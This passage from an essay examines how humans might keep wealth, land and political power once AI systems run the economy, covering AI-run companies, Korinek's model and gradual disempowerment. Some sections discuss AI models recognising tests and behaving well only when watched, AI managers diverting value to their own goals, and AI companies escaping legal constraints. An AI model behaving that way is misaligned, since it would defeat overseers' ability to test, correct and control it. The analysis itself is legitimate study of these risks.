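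The bill must wait until Delaware's legislature returns in January 2027. The law firm Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) suggests money is part of the motive, because company fees and taxes bring in about a third of the state's revenue and Texas and Nevada have been luring companies away. James Comer, who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, objects that the plan could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from the consequences of reckless behaviour, according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an*.

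On paper, a Delaware AI company's wealth would still have an owner, because the company's member is in much the same position as a shareholder. But that member may be another company. The draft also allows any lawful purpose except banking, for profit or not, according to WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*. That could cover a foundation like the philanthropist's, at least during the trial.

### Should the law let AI systems own property?

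The main practical argument for AI property is that an agent with something to lose is easier to deter. Courts can't imprison software, and they rarely hold people liable for harm those people couldn't foresee or prevent. Hadfield and Koh describe two ways to make AI agents accountable. Every agent could have a registered human who is liable for whatever it does, which would mean changing those limits. Or agents could become legal persons with their own assets, which a court could seize to pay damages.

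Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose a compromise called the "A-corp", a company that AI systems run but identifiable humans own. It could hold property, make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. A secure digital certificate would authorise its actions, so courts could tell which A-corp had acted. AI systems need resources to pursue their goals, so those in charge of an A-corp would have reason to obey the law and to share control only with systems that share their goals. Arbel and colleagues add that systems that can get resources lawfully have less reason to steal them, and that A-corps profiting from trade would help defend the legal order against an AI system that attacked it.

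Human ownership would prevent value leakage, but it also weakens the incentive. Arbel and colleagues concede in a footnote that an owner who dislikes what the AI managers want could take all the assets as dividends and close the company. They suggest that owners of successful A-corps might instead let their AI managers use some of the assets for the managers' own goals, as a kind of salary. That would still be value leakage, even though the owners had agreed to it. An agent with $100 million has much more to lose than one with $100, but no human can use that $100 million.

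Arbel and colleagues respond to the worry about AI wealth by arguing that, without A-corps, the returns from automation may well go to the few companies that develop and own the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and share out the proceeds, and AI managers might not respond to a tax by working less, as people sometimes do. This is a fair reply for people who own no shares in those few companies, but it assumes that voters could still tax A-corps once these owned much of the economy.

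There is also a moral case for letting wealth go to the machines. AI Frontiers notes that some experts think AI systems may be conscious or become so, which would raise the question of whether they deserve rights. On that view, a peaceful fall in humanity's share might be no worse than parents handing over the world to their children. Hoel and Aguirre reply that today's systems are unlikely to be conscious, and that even a conscious one would lack the single enduring self that personhood requires.

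Hoel and Aguirre also oppose companies without humans. They argue that almost any right granted to AI systems would lead to more, until humans had lost control, and they want the law to require a natural person in charge of every AI system. AI Frontiers sees a similar danger in letting AI agents own property and control companies, since a very capable agent could use those rights to amass wealth at everyone else's expense. But it opposes blanket bans, partly because such an agent might do so without any legal rights. It prefers narrower bans, for example on access to bank accounts or the stock market.

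AI companies could also fail to provide the accountability that is supposed to justify them. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues this in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can split one business among many of them. Suppose an owner puts $1,000 into each of 1,000 entities, and one of them causes $500,000 of damage. The victims can recover only $1,000, whereas a single company with the same $1 million could have paid in full. Many entities may also run on the same AI model, so one defect could make them all cause harm at once.

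This objection is about human owners who keep their profits and leave the losses to others. A small minimum capital requirement for each entity wouldn't fix this. A large one would help victims more, but it would also put more wealth under AI management.

### AI agents with money today

Software has traded on a huge scale for years without owning anything. Hadfield and Koh mention that automated trading probably worsened the "flash crash" of 2010, which wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. The trading programs belonged to firms, which kept the profits and bore the losses.

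A few newer projects present the AI agent itself as the owner. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot created by the developer Andy Ayrey. Other people later sent it a joke cryptocurrency it had promoted, and its holdings passed $1 million. This wealth came from gifts and speculation, so it is little evidence of whether an AI agent could earn a fortune by running a business.

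In 2026 another developer, Justice Conder, said that his agent Manfred had formed its own company, which he believed to be a first. Posts in Manfred's name mention a tax number, an insured bank account and a digital wallet, according to Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet*. The American tax authority requires applicants for such a number to name a human as the responsible party, so a person is probably responsible for the company even if Manfred filled in the forms.

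The law matters less with cryptocurrency, because anyone who has a wallet's secret key can spend what is in it, including an AI agent that isn't the legal owner. But an agent without legal standing can't sue a supplier who cheats it, or register land or a power station in its own name. To build up much productive capital, it would need a human or a company to act as the owner on paper, and it could pay one to do that.

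## Could rising prices of land and energy exclude the members?

Heavy spending or value leakage could shrink the members' share of all wealth even while their income rose a thousandfold. For most purchases, this would do them no harm. Robots can make another dress for anyone who pays, so a rival who buys a million doesn't leave the members with fewer. But nobody can make more land, sunlight or ores, so a renter gets only what the other bidders leave.

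If everyone spends the same fraction of their wealth on renting land, a group with 1 percent of the wealth gets 1 percent of the land. Suppose again that the group consumes 3 percent of its wealth each year and its rivals consume 1 percent. Once the group's share of wealth is small, it falls by about 2 percent a year, so the land the group can afford to rent halves about every 35 years (ln(2)/0.02). Faster growth doesn't help if total rent rises in proportion to total wealth.

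| Return on capital | Group's wealth after 35 years | Rent per acre after 35 years | Land the group can rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 times as much | 4 times as much | Half as much |
| 30% | 11,600 times as much | 23,200 times as much | Half as much |

The members could delay their exclusion by bidding a larger fraction of their wealth. Doubling the fraction delays it by 35 years, and multiplying the fraction by ten delays it by 115.

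How soon the loss would hurt depends on how many members there are. People grow crops on about 1.6 billion of the roughly 13 billion hectares of land outside Antarctica, or 0.2 hectares per person. If the members were all of humanity, they would have less than today's cropland once they could rent only 12 percent of the land. A million members would need 0.0015 percent of the land to have the same cropland per person, and their share would take more than three centuries to fall from 1 percent to that level. If yields rose by 2 percent a year, the members' harvest would stay the same as their land shrank, until yields approached the limit set by sunlight.

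Cheap machine-made goods don't always push rents up. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models an economy with one good that machines can multiply and one in fixed supply. Rents on the fixed good rise only if automation reduces the resources that go into the machine-made good. A household might spend $600 of its $1,000 on machine-made goods before their price halves. If it then buys 50 percent more of them, it spends $450 and has more left to bid for land. If it buys three times as many, it spends $900 and has less left. Falling rents alone wouldn't let the members keep their land, because their rivals would pay the lower rents too.

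### Korinek's model of humans and machines

*Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018), by the economist Anton Korinek, models humans and machines as direct competitors for the same resources. Korinek later presented the model in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2019), but the 2018 paper sets out the mathematics most clearly. Economists usually treat people as agents who consume and machines as objects that people invest in. In Korinek's model, both absorb resources to maintain themselves and multiply, and both supply work. A population grows if its members absorb more than they need for upkeep, and shrinks if they absorb less.

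In the simplest version, output is T^α(A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1−α). T is the fixed stock of land or energy, L_h and L_m are the numbers of humans and machines, A_h and A_m measure how much work each human and each machine does, and α is the fraction of output that goes to the owners of T. The populations stop changing when each human and each machine receives just enough output to cover its upkeep.

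In this model, a machine uses resources that could have supported people, so even humans who own everything gain from building one only if (1 − α) times its work per unit of upkeep exceeds a human's. If α is one half, the machine must do more than twice as much work as a person for the same upkeep.

Above that threshold, the human population depends on who owns the land. The table gives that population for α of one half, where 1 is the population the land could support without machines.

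| Land that humans own | Humans, if a machine does 4 people's work | Humans, if a machine does 40 people's work |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.33 | 10.3 |
| 50% | 0.93 | 7.6 |
| 10% | 0.22 | 1.9 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

The humans in the bottom row can't survive on wages. Even in the top row, with machines that do 4 people's work, wages cover only a quarter of a person's upkeep, and the rest comes from rent. If machines own all the land, the wage falls to an eighth of a person's upkeep, or to an eightieth with the better machines. Restrepo's guarantee that workers earn as much as they would without machines doesn't hold here, as he warned it might not when people and machines compete for a scarce resource.

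Korinek's general result is that as machines become ever more productive, the human population tends to zero unless at least one of three conditions holds:

- Humans keep all the rents, and machines get only their upkeep.
- Machines have no use for any of the fixed resources that go into goods for humans.
- Machines depend on some good that only human labour can produce.

The third condition fails by definition in an automated economy. The second looks unlikely to hold on Earth, since a solar farm can use the same field and sunlight as a wheat farm, though it might hold if the machines moved to places where humans don't live. The first is stricter than necessary in the simple version, because a fixed stake is enough if humans never lose it. Humans who own a tenth of the land do badly alongside machines that do 4 people's work, but with machines that do 40 people's work, their rents could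 support almost twice the original population.

The members might still lose their land to machines. Korinek's *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018) lists several ways machines could gain resources, including greater productivity, greater patience, superior intelligence and brute force. Greater productivity and patience would let machines buy the land lawfully if they could own property. Legal personhood alone wouldn't be enough, since Korinek notes that machines are "emancipated but broke" in the outcome where humans take all the rents.

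He also rejects the idea that an economy needs human customers. In the bottom row of the table, machines produce everything for other machines, and the economy still works. If he is right, losing the pensioners' business would hurt Moravec's robot companies much less than Moravec assumed.

One of Korinek's examples is the horse, whose numbers in the United States collapsed after tractors took over farm work. Horses owned no land, so the comparison fits workers without property much better than a group that lives on rents.

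### Would the rentiers be poor?

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines a crowded future economy in which most biological humans are "idle rentiers who eke out a marginal living on their savings". Their world has anti-ageing medicine, virtual reality and superintelligent machines, but they may be unable to afford any of it.

Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, thinks this is possible but not especially likely. In *Superintelligence 18* (Grace, 2015), she replies that people would do quite well if they had some capital, didn't lose too much of it to theft or clever manoeuvring, and didn't multiply too fast, and she considers these risks fairly small.

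Grace's reply depends on what kind of capital people own. While the economy is growing fast, almost any broad investment would make a modest saver rich. In Korinek's model, growth eventually stops, and by then machines have multiplied until each produces only enough to pay for its own upkeep. Savings held entirely in robots would then earn nothing, while the same savings in land would earn rent. Bostrom's poor rentiers are therefore quite plausible if they own robots rather than land.

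But even a small share of the Earth's resources could support a comfortable life. Humanity uses less than one five-thousandth of the energy that reaches the Earth's surface as sunlight (Trammell and Korinek 2023, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*). With solar panels that convert a fifth of the sunlight they receive, 0.1 percent of that sunlight would supply all the energy humanity uses today. If a group began with 90 percent of all wealth and each year consumed two percentage points more of its wealth than its rivals did of theirs, its share would take about 450 years to fall to 0.1 percent.

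So Grace could be right for several centuries, and Bostrom could be right afterward. Either population growth among the members or value leakage could make that change come sooner.

### How soon would resources run short?

*The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size* (Eden and Kuruc, 2024) reports that natural resources (fossil fuels, minerals, timber, cropland and pasture) account for less than 5 percent of world income, a share that shows no trend over the past half century. The world's population doubled over the same period, which should have raised the share noticeably if resources had been a serious bottleneck.

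The low figure leaves renters room to bid more. If the average bidder spends 5 percent of their income on natural resources, members willing to spend everything they had could outbid the average twentyfold, which would offset about 150 years of decline at 2 percent a year. If resources already took nearly all of everyone's income, the members would have no such reserve.

Trammell and Patel expect the share to rise to 100 percent only near the limits of technology, when solar panels and robot factories fill the world, and think it may stay low for a long time before then. Trammell and Korinek also consider a hard resource limit unlikely in the foreseeable future. They add that the rare-earth metals used in electronics occur in low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust, so people with enough energy can keep extracting them.

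The historical evidence is a weaker guide to an automated economy than to the present one. Eden and Kuruc assume that the long-run population will stay near the range of past experience. That is reasonable for humans, but robots could multiply far beyond that range. "A long time" may also mean many doublings of the economy rather than many years. Energy use would take more than four centuries to match the sunlight reaching the Earth's surface if it grew by 2 percent a year, but about three decades if it grew by 30 percent.

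Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* guesses at a 1 in 3 chance that human wages will fall below what a person needs to survive within the next 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. Land matters mainly to the longer forecast. In the short run, Epoch AI expects the shortage to be of railways, factories and other equipment that takes longer to build than computers. Later, as innovation slows, a growing population of AI workers could bid up land until food becomes too expensive for anyone who lives on wages. Epoch AI notes that the forecast covers only wages, not welfare in general, so people with other income could still live well.

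### Owning the land

Rising rents can't price out a group that owns its land and energy supply, because it pays the rent to itself. In Song's model, if people divide what they have left after buying machine-made goods equally between land and everything else, a group's share of land use is the average of its share of land ownership and its share of all purchasing power from other sources. A group with 1 percent of that other purchasing power and no land would use 0.5 percent of the land. If it owned 20 percent of the land, it would use 10.5 percent and lease out the rest. If its other purchasing power then fell to zero, it would still use 10 percent, whereas a group that owned no land would use none.

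Ownership can also stop the group's share of income from falling to zero. A group that owns 1 percent of the world's natural resources, and never sells any, receives 0.05 percent of world income while resources earn 5 percent of the total. If resources came to earn everything, the same holdings would bring in 1 percent. (Expansion into space would make any holding on Earth a tiny fraction of the total, but the fields would feed just as many people.)

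Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, but Trammell and Patel argue that most of a typical home's value comes from the building and from being near other people, rather than from the land itself. The median American house costs $411,000, which would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. A country's people also don't necessarily own its land. Foreigners own about half of South Africa's natural resources, for example. The Australia Project is in a much better position because it buys its territory outright before the machines have bid up the price.

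Owners can still lose land by selling it to pay for other things. Korinek proposes, among other remedies, a "human reservation" that would give humans restricted property rights. If they could not sell their land, the arrangement would resemble the strict settlements that kept British landowners in farmland while its value collapsed. A ban on selling would serve the members well if land became the economy's scarcest asset, but would leave them holding the wrong asset if another resource became scarcer.

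Taxes could turn owners back into something like renters. Governments like land taxes because taxing land doesn't reduce the amount of it, and landlords can't move it abroad. Suppose a family grows $500 worth of vegetables a year on an acre that a solar company would rent for $10,000. A tax of 20 percent of the rental value costs the family $2,000, four times what the vegetables are worth. The family could pay by leasing out a fifth of the acre and keep farming the rest. At 100 percent, it would have to lease out the whole acre or pay the full market rent from other income, as a tenant would.

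A tax on the land's price would take a larger share of the rent as growth slowed. If rents are steady and investors want a 4 percent return after tax, an annual tax of 2 percent of the price takes a third of the rent. If they will accept 1 percent, the land's price rises and the same tax takes two thirds. Whether the members lose depends on who receives the money. If a government taxed all land, including land held by machines and their owners, and paid the proceeds to the members, it could support them even if they owned no land. Trammell and Patel point out that such a tax can't raise more than the total rent, which is about 5 percent of income today, or much more if urban land is included.

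A forced sale at the full market price would leave the members just as wealthy on the day of the sale but no longer protected from rising rents. If they invested the money and kept consuming two percentage points more of their wealth each year than their rivals, the amount of land they could rent would halve every 35 years. They would also miss any rise in land values that wasn't already reflected in the sale price. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the US Supreme Court allowed a Connecticut city to buy out unwilling homeowners for a private redevelopment that was expected to bring jobs and tax revenue. A government that applied the same reasoning to an automated economy could justify forcing the sale of almost any farm or home to make way for a power station.

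## Would the members still control the machines and the government?

Members who own their land and machines could still lose both if the government stopped defending their property rights. Jan Kulveit, a researcher at Charles University in Prague, points out in the 2026 essay *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* that a property right is often just a row in a database run by a state or a company. The row has value only while a government is able to detect violations and has the force and the will to stop them. Kulveit names Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* as an example of economic work that leaves such assumptions unstated. The criticism is fair for their forecast of who would inherit the most, which assumes that property is secure. But later in their essay, Trammell and Patel also ask whether voters could keep control of a state that no longer needed their work.

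### What a government gets from its people

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) gives two reasons why states and companies look after ordinary people. People bring in taxes or profits, and they can threaten a leader's hold on power by voting or revolting. Suppose a government spends $20,000 on schooling that raises a child's lifetime earnings by $100,000. At a tax rate of 30 percent, the government gets back $30,000, so it would pay for the schooling even if it cared only about revenue. If machines do all the work, it gets back nothing, and revenue alone would give it no reason to pay.

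The name "intelligence curse" comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and stay poorer than countries with more varied economies. Many of these countries are "rentier states", a term whose modern meaning Ross, in *Politics of the resource curse*, traces to Hossein Mahdavy, who used it in 1970 for states that receive large rents from foreigners. Hazem Beblawi added in 1987 that the money goes directly to the government and that only a few people help generate it. An automated economy would need even fewer people than an oilfield, although much of the money might come from domestic companies.

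Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* reports that many studies link oil to autocracy, weak bureaucracies, civil conflict and slow growth. But the link with autocracy is disputed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) tracked countries for up to two centuries and found that they did not generally become more autocratic as their oil and mineral income rose. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) replied that the effect appears only after the 1970s, when governments took over most of the oil income that foreign companies had kept. If they are right, the danger comes from money going directly to the government, which counts against schemes that pay the members through the state.

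Rentier states also differ enormously. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both received a little over $8,000 per person in resource income between 1995 and 2014. Each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats want above all to stay in power, so they share the money when they face a credible threat of revolt. Oman's ruler shared it to prevent an uprising, even though he didn't need a healthy workforce to pump oil.

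Drago and Laine doubt that such threats would protect people in an automated economy. The ruler would still have no economic reason to care about them, and could return to repression once the danger had passed. Advanced AI would also let a government spot nearly every plot early, and cheap autonomous drones could defeat an armed uprising. The ability to defeat an uprising matters most, because Oman's ruler could have returned to repression too, yet public services there kept improving for decades, perhaps because a new revolt was always possible. A government that could make revolt hopeless would no longer face that restraint.

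Norwegians have benefited from their country's oil without any threat of revolt. Norway's government gets about 30 percent of its revenue from oil, and the Democratic Republic of Congo's government gets about a third from mining. Yet Norway's oil fund holds more than $300,000 per citizen, while nearly three quarters of Congolese people live on less than $2.15 a day. So the source of a government's money doesn't determine how it treats its people. Norway already had a stable democracy, honest officials and a critical press when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research showing that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries with strong democracies did not.

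This is encouraging for a group that has good institutions before automation arrives. But Norwegians still work, pay income tax and staff their own ministries, police and army. In a fully automated Norway they would do none of this, and no oil state has been in that position.

### When institutions stop running on people

Institutions now get more from people than tax revenue. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states, companies and culture serve human interests partly because of explicit pressure, such as votes, strikes and boycotts, and partly because they can't work without human labour and thought. People rarely notice this implicit reason because institutions have always depended on people.

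A government that wants to crush a peaceful protest needs soldiers to shoot, clerks to process the arrests and judges to convict. Any of them may refuse or stall, and many have relatives among the protesters. With automated weapons, files and courts, the government wouldn't need their cooperation. Drago and Laine mention that weapons also affected politics in the ancient world. Bronze was so scarce that only a small chariot-riding elite could fight with it, and that elite held power. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole infantries, and power and wealth then became less concentrated, but a robot army would need even fewer people than the charioteers did.

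Competition would push companies to automate their decisions. If one firm waits a day for its human board to approve each decision and a competitor's AI system decides in a second, the first firm's owners will be under pressure to stop requiring the board's approval. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that anyone could closely oversee AI work at such speed and scale. The members might still own the companies but be unable to follow their decisions or usefully question them.

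But shareholders already know very little about what their companies do, and they still receive dividends. They would lose that income only if someone diverted it, such as AI managers with their own goals, a few insiders or a government. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives much more detail on how people would stop understanding and directing the economy than on how every human owner would stop getting paid. Its argument is therefore more convincing as a warning that most people would lose power than that all of them would. The people most likely to take power from a minority living on the machines' output might be a few of its own members, such as officials or founders.

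The argument about culture is the most speculative. Beliefs and customs have always needed people to carry them on, so those that ruined a community tended to disappear with it. AI systems could write, spread and preserve ideas whether or not they were good for people. A small example of a pattern spreading between machines is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, later models learned from the posts, and other companies' models could easily be led into the same behaviour. AI companies noticed, however, and now usually train their products to avoid it.

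Machines could also change what the members want. Kulveit's 2026 essay compares people among far more capable AI systems to a five-year-old with her parents. Her parents can usually change what she wants without forcing her, by pointing out consequences or showing her something new. Moravec made a similar comparison for robot companies that steer their customers. Members in that position might hold honest elections and still vote for whatever the machines had led them to prefer.

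People normally rely on one institution to restrain another, for example when a government regulates a harmful industry. Kulveit and colleagues think this would fail because the restrained institution can also influence the other, as when tobacco companies used their profits to sway politicians and public opinion. People can also lose influence over an institution when it steps in to help them. Suppose a worker pays $15,000 a year in tax and receives $10,000 in public services. If she emigrates, the government is $5,000 a year worse off. After automation she loses her wage, pays no tax and depends on a basic income of $50,000 a year from the government, which would save that amount by getting rid of her.

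Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the milder one, people stay rich through shares or a basic income but lose their say in how the economy develops. In the harsher one, they can't afford food, land or energy. The milder outcome might last a long time, but people would have no way to stop it from turning into the harsher one.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that these accounts assume AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. Mass unemployment or a political backlash could interrupt that progress, and people would have the most leverage early on, while the economy still needed many of them. Kulveit and colleagues reply that those who resist the pressure to automate would lose out to those who don't. That reply depends on how strong the competition is, and an interruption would be much easier to arrange within one country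 than in every country at once.

### People who are paid without working

Trammell and Ho suggest that this argument may be too fatalistic. Practically every developed country makes large payments to people whose labour employers don't value highly, including the old, the disabled and the destitute. These payments depend on what taxpayers expect of one another. If a rich citizen evades his taxes, the others fund the courts that make him stop, and each of them pays partly because the rest would enforce the tax against them too. This arrangement doesn't require the recipients to work, so in principle it could continue forever.

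Pensions are the most impressive example, since rich countries spend about 8 percent of their output on public pensions and retired people vote in large numbers. But workers also benefit from the system, because they expect to retire one day and many would otherwise have to support their own parents. Disability payments similarly insure anyone who might have an accident. The owners of an automated economy could be sure of never needing a basic income, so they would have no such reason to support one. The destitute are a closer parallel, because most taxpayers never expect to join them. Governments do support them, but usually much less generously than they support pensioners.

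These examples show that people can live for a long time on payments from others who could stop paying without serious harm to themselves, but not that the payments would continue once the recipients made up nearly the whole population and had no working relatives to vote alongside them.

Trammell and Patel think a democracy would find it easier to redistribute income after full automation. High taxes can discourage people from working hard or starting companies, but this would no longer matter if machines did both. Voters also tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. So the members of a democratic group would have good reasons to vote themselves a generous income, as long as the government still obeyed them.

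### The power to disrupt

Some economists argue that democracy spread because industry gave power to masses of workers who could organise, and that it would fade once they lost that power. Trammell and Patel reply that power can come from the ability to destroy as well as from being needed for production. They imagine a disgruntled worker who threatens to release a virus unless the rich pay him $100,000 a year. This would be a crime today, but they regard that as a political fact rather than a technological one. They don't recommend giving everyone a virus, but they hope people can find a milder form of power that would let them demand a say in how laws are written without being able to devastate the world. They compare this to people going to the gym now that most work is no longer physical enough to keep them fit.

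The members have most reason to fear a state run by machines, but the virus would be least effective as a threat against one. It would endanger ministers and human owners but not robots, which could keep the power stations running through any epidemic. Most of the dead would be members of the group and other humans.

It would also be hard to share such a power safely. If one person in a million were willing to release a virus, a group of ten million would contain about ten such people, and it would take only one of them to release it. The government would then have a strong reason to watch everybody all the time, which would make it harder for the members to organise opposition.

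Sabotaging computers and power lines would harm machines more than people. But members could hardly outwit a state's AI systems without capable ones of their own, so their ability to disrupt would depend on which machines they already controlled.

### Would shares or a switch help?

The kill switch that Trammell and Ho include in their ranking avoids some of these problems. It harms equipment instead of people, and each switch stops only its owner's machines, so the group's power grows with the number who use it, as in a strike or an election. In a group of ten million, ten reckless people could destroy a millionth of the machines, while five million acting together could destroy half.

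Fast growth would weaken it, though. If the members destroyed some of the machines and the rest kept multiplying at the usual rate, the economy would take this long to return to its previous size:

| Machines destroyed | Recovery if the economy grows 3% a year | Recovery if it doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 months | 5 days |
| 10% | 3.6 years | 8 weeks |
| 50% | 23 years | 1 year |

A government might accept a five-day delay to permanently stop paying people. It would worry more during a war, when losing half its machines for even a few weeks could mean defeat. It could also build new machines without switches. If the number of machines doubled every year and none of the new ones had switches, only an eighth of all machines would have them after three years. The members would therefore need to control the factories as well as the existing machines.

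The switch would work better as a defence against confiscation than as a way to demand more, because members who use it also destroy their own income. They would hesitate to do this for a 5 percent increase, and the government would know it. But they would have little to lose if the government were about to confiscate the machines anyway.

Ordinary shares protect their owners against a government that is stingy but law-abiding. Such a government can cut a basic income in its next budget, much as Alaska's leaders cut the dividend, but to take people's shares it would have to change property law or break it. This could give the members time to organise while they still had votes and money. Shares offer much less protection against a government that is willing to seize them, since it can simply change the database that records who owns them. Holding some shares abroad would help, as long as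 the foreign government remained friendly.

### Would the machines stay loyal?

Votes, shares and switches are useful only if the machines obey the law. Moravec wanted to build the law into them. In his design, a robot company has very powerful modules that make plans and predict the results, and much simpler modules that determine which results it finds desirable. People would specify the simpler modules, perhaps by including all of company law, along with human rights, rules against monopolies and weightings to settle conflicts between them. If a company considered bribing an official to win a contract, it would find the predicted result repellent and drop the plan, even if nobody could have caught it. Moravec expected such companies to be "happy to die to ensure their legality". He also thought they would enjoy serving people, so keeping them in bondage would not take the force that human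 slavery required.

He expected that people would need to tune the first version of the rules for a while, because companies might find creative interpretations of the law. An accident or a malicious person could still produce a rogue company with superhuman intelligence, so he included a rule that law-abiding companies must act together against outlaws, by refusing to deal with them or by using force. Further rules would limit the dangerous powers that companies could sell to people.

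This mutual policing depends on the companies having different faults. Suppose nine companies police one another, a majority must act to stop a rogue, and each has a 5 percent chance of failing to act. If their failures are independent, the chance that five or more fail together is about 1 in 30,000. If all nine run on the same AI model and share its defects, the chance is 1 in 20. Splitting a monopoly into nine companies would therefore achieve little if they all bought their AI from the same supplier.

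Today's AI systems also lack the simple module that Moravec wanted people to write. Developers train a large neural network on examples and rewards, and its goals, so far as it has any, are spread across billions of numbers that nobody can read as they would a written law. Developers can train the system to follow written rules, but they have to judge the result mainly by watching what it does.

Good behaviour in a test is hard to interpret, because AI models can sometimes recognise tests, and a disloyal model that suspected one would behave as well as a loyal model. A model that suspects it is being tested almost all the time may behave well almost all the time, which would be reassuring as long as it couldn't tell tests from real situations. But a system that had run a country's factories and police for years would have much better evidence that it wasn't being tested. Moravec's tuning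 period has the same weakness, because people can correct only the misbehaviour they see.

Perfectly obedient machines would bring a different danger. Drago and Laine note that a coup today needs many people to go along with it, whereas an AI army could follow whoever held the permissions in its software. If a minister changed those permissions, the machines would help the minister against the members.

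Machines bound by law could refuse an illegal order, as a soldier or a judge can today, and this could replace some of the protection that Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose. But that protection would depend on who can amend the law. In Moravec's scheme the voters can, though they could lose this power to a ruler who suspended parliament, as Kuwait's emir did in 2024. If nobody could amend the law, no ruler could turn the machines against the members by changing it, but the members could never correct its mistakes.

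## Would less generous rivals outgrow the group?

Moravec expected his retired humans to fall behind even if the machines on Earth stayed loyal and voters kept control of the law. The rivals would develop in space, where they would not have to fund human pensions.

### Moravec's wild frontier

In Moravec's account, voters put high taxes on large, dangerous facilities on Earth, while customers keep demanding new products that require enormous research projects. Robot companies respond by moving their research into space. A small "seed" colony can land on an asteroid, use its minerals and sunlight to build a laboratory of almost any size, and radio new designs home. At this stage the law still binds the company, and its profits still help pay pensions.

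In Moravec's scenario, some of the parent companies then fail, and their space divisions carry on without owners, taxes or customers. He calls these divisions "Exes", along with the former humans who gave up their pensions to remake themselves in space. The ex-humans never had any law built into them. The ex-companies did, but they rarely meet the situations it covers, and the law's influence fades as they redesign themselves without voters to direct them. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, Moravec called an orphaned division "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife".

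The Exes compete for material and energy, and those that fall behind are likely to become raw material for their neighbours. Moravec concludes that this frontier will develop faster than Earth's tame economy. He would extend the companies' duty to suppress outlaws into a planetary defence, but he doesn't explain how a slower economy could keep defending itself against a faster one. In the interview he predicted that the space machines would outstrip those on Earth and eventually want the planet. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," he said, according to Elon University.

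Stronger neighbours might arise without taking the planet. Moravec gives no growth rates for judging whether they would arise, and the pension is only one of several things that slow growth on his Earth. Voters also ban freely growing superintelligence, limit how far people may enhance themselves, and may put the Moon off limits to industry.

### Bostrom's argument about competing powers

Bostrom makes a more general argument that doesn't depend on space. Applied to an enclave that supports its members, it runs as follows:

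1. Eudaemonic agents, or an enclave's pensioners, use resources in ways that don't make them more competitive.
2. A government can protect these agents within its own borders, for example by taxing their more efficient competitors and subsidising them.
3. Unless this protection happens to be the most productive policy available, it costs the territory some output.
4. Governments elsewhere that care only about output don't bear this cost, so their territories grow faster.
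5. In the long run, the protective territory becomes marginal, dies out or gives up its policy.

The policy could end long before any rival overtakes the territory. If its leaders foresee this, they may cut back in advance to stay competitive, and members would lose their pensions. Bostrom adds that rivals might overtake it quite soon if they are uploads, which can reproduce very quickly. He concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could protect such agents permanently, since it would have no outside competitors.

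The argument is valid, but a territory's share of world output can become marginal even while its members grow richer every year. How soon this happens depends on how much growth the territory gives up.

### How large is the handicap?

Suppose an enclave and a rival start out the same size and can both earn 30 percent a year. The enclave's members consume 3 percent of its wealth each year, so it grows at 27 percent, while the rival consumes nothing. With that three-point difference, the rival becomes ten times as large as the enclave after ln(10)/0.03, or about 77, years. If restrictions on technology hold the enclave to 30 percent while the rival grows at 60, the rival gains the same lead in less than eight years.

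The last column of the table adds a physical limit, assuming that the two economies each start with half of today's world energy use and that their energy use grows in proportion to their output.

| Enclave's growth | Rival's growth | Years until the rival is 10 times as large | Enclave's own growth by then | Rival's lead when the two need all the sunlight that reaches the Earth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
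| 27% | 30% | 77 | A billionfold | 2.6 times |
| 15% | 30% | 15 | Tenfold | 130 times |
| 30% | 60% | 8 | Tenfold | 130 times |

The members' consumption in the first row puts the enclave at only a small disadvantage. If growth stopped at the limit of the Earth's sunlight, after about 31 years, the rival would be less than three times as large as the enclave. In the second row, the enclave instead taxes away half of all profits and its members spend the money. A pension therefore slows the enclave's growth only slightly if it takes a small share of wealth, but substantially if it takes a large share of income.

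A fixed pension takes a smaller share of wealth as the economy grows. Paying eight billion people $50,000 each would cost $400 trillion a year, about as much as all household wealth today. If the world's wealth grew a thousandfold, the same payments would take 0.1 percent of it each year. A rival that paid no pensions would then need about 2,300 years to build a tenfold lead from that advantage alone.

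Caution about technology could slow growth much more. Suppose a robot factory takes a year to build a copy of itself, and the enclave requires a six-month safety inspection before each copy starts work. The enclave's industry then doubles every 18 months and the rival's every 12, so the rival is ten times as large after ten years. But if accidents from skipping inspections destroyed half of the rival's machines every three years, the rival would grow no faster than the enclave. Restrictions that prevent disasters may therefore slow growth only a little on balance, or even speed it up. The danger for the enclave lies in refusing to use a technology that most users survive.

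### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

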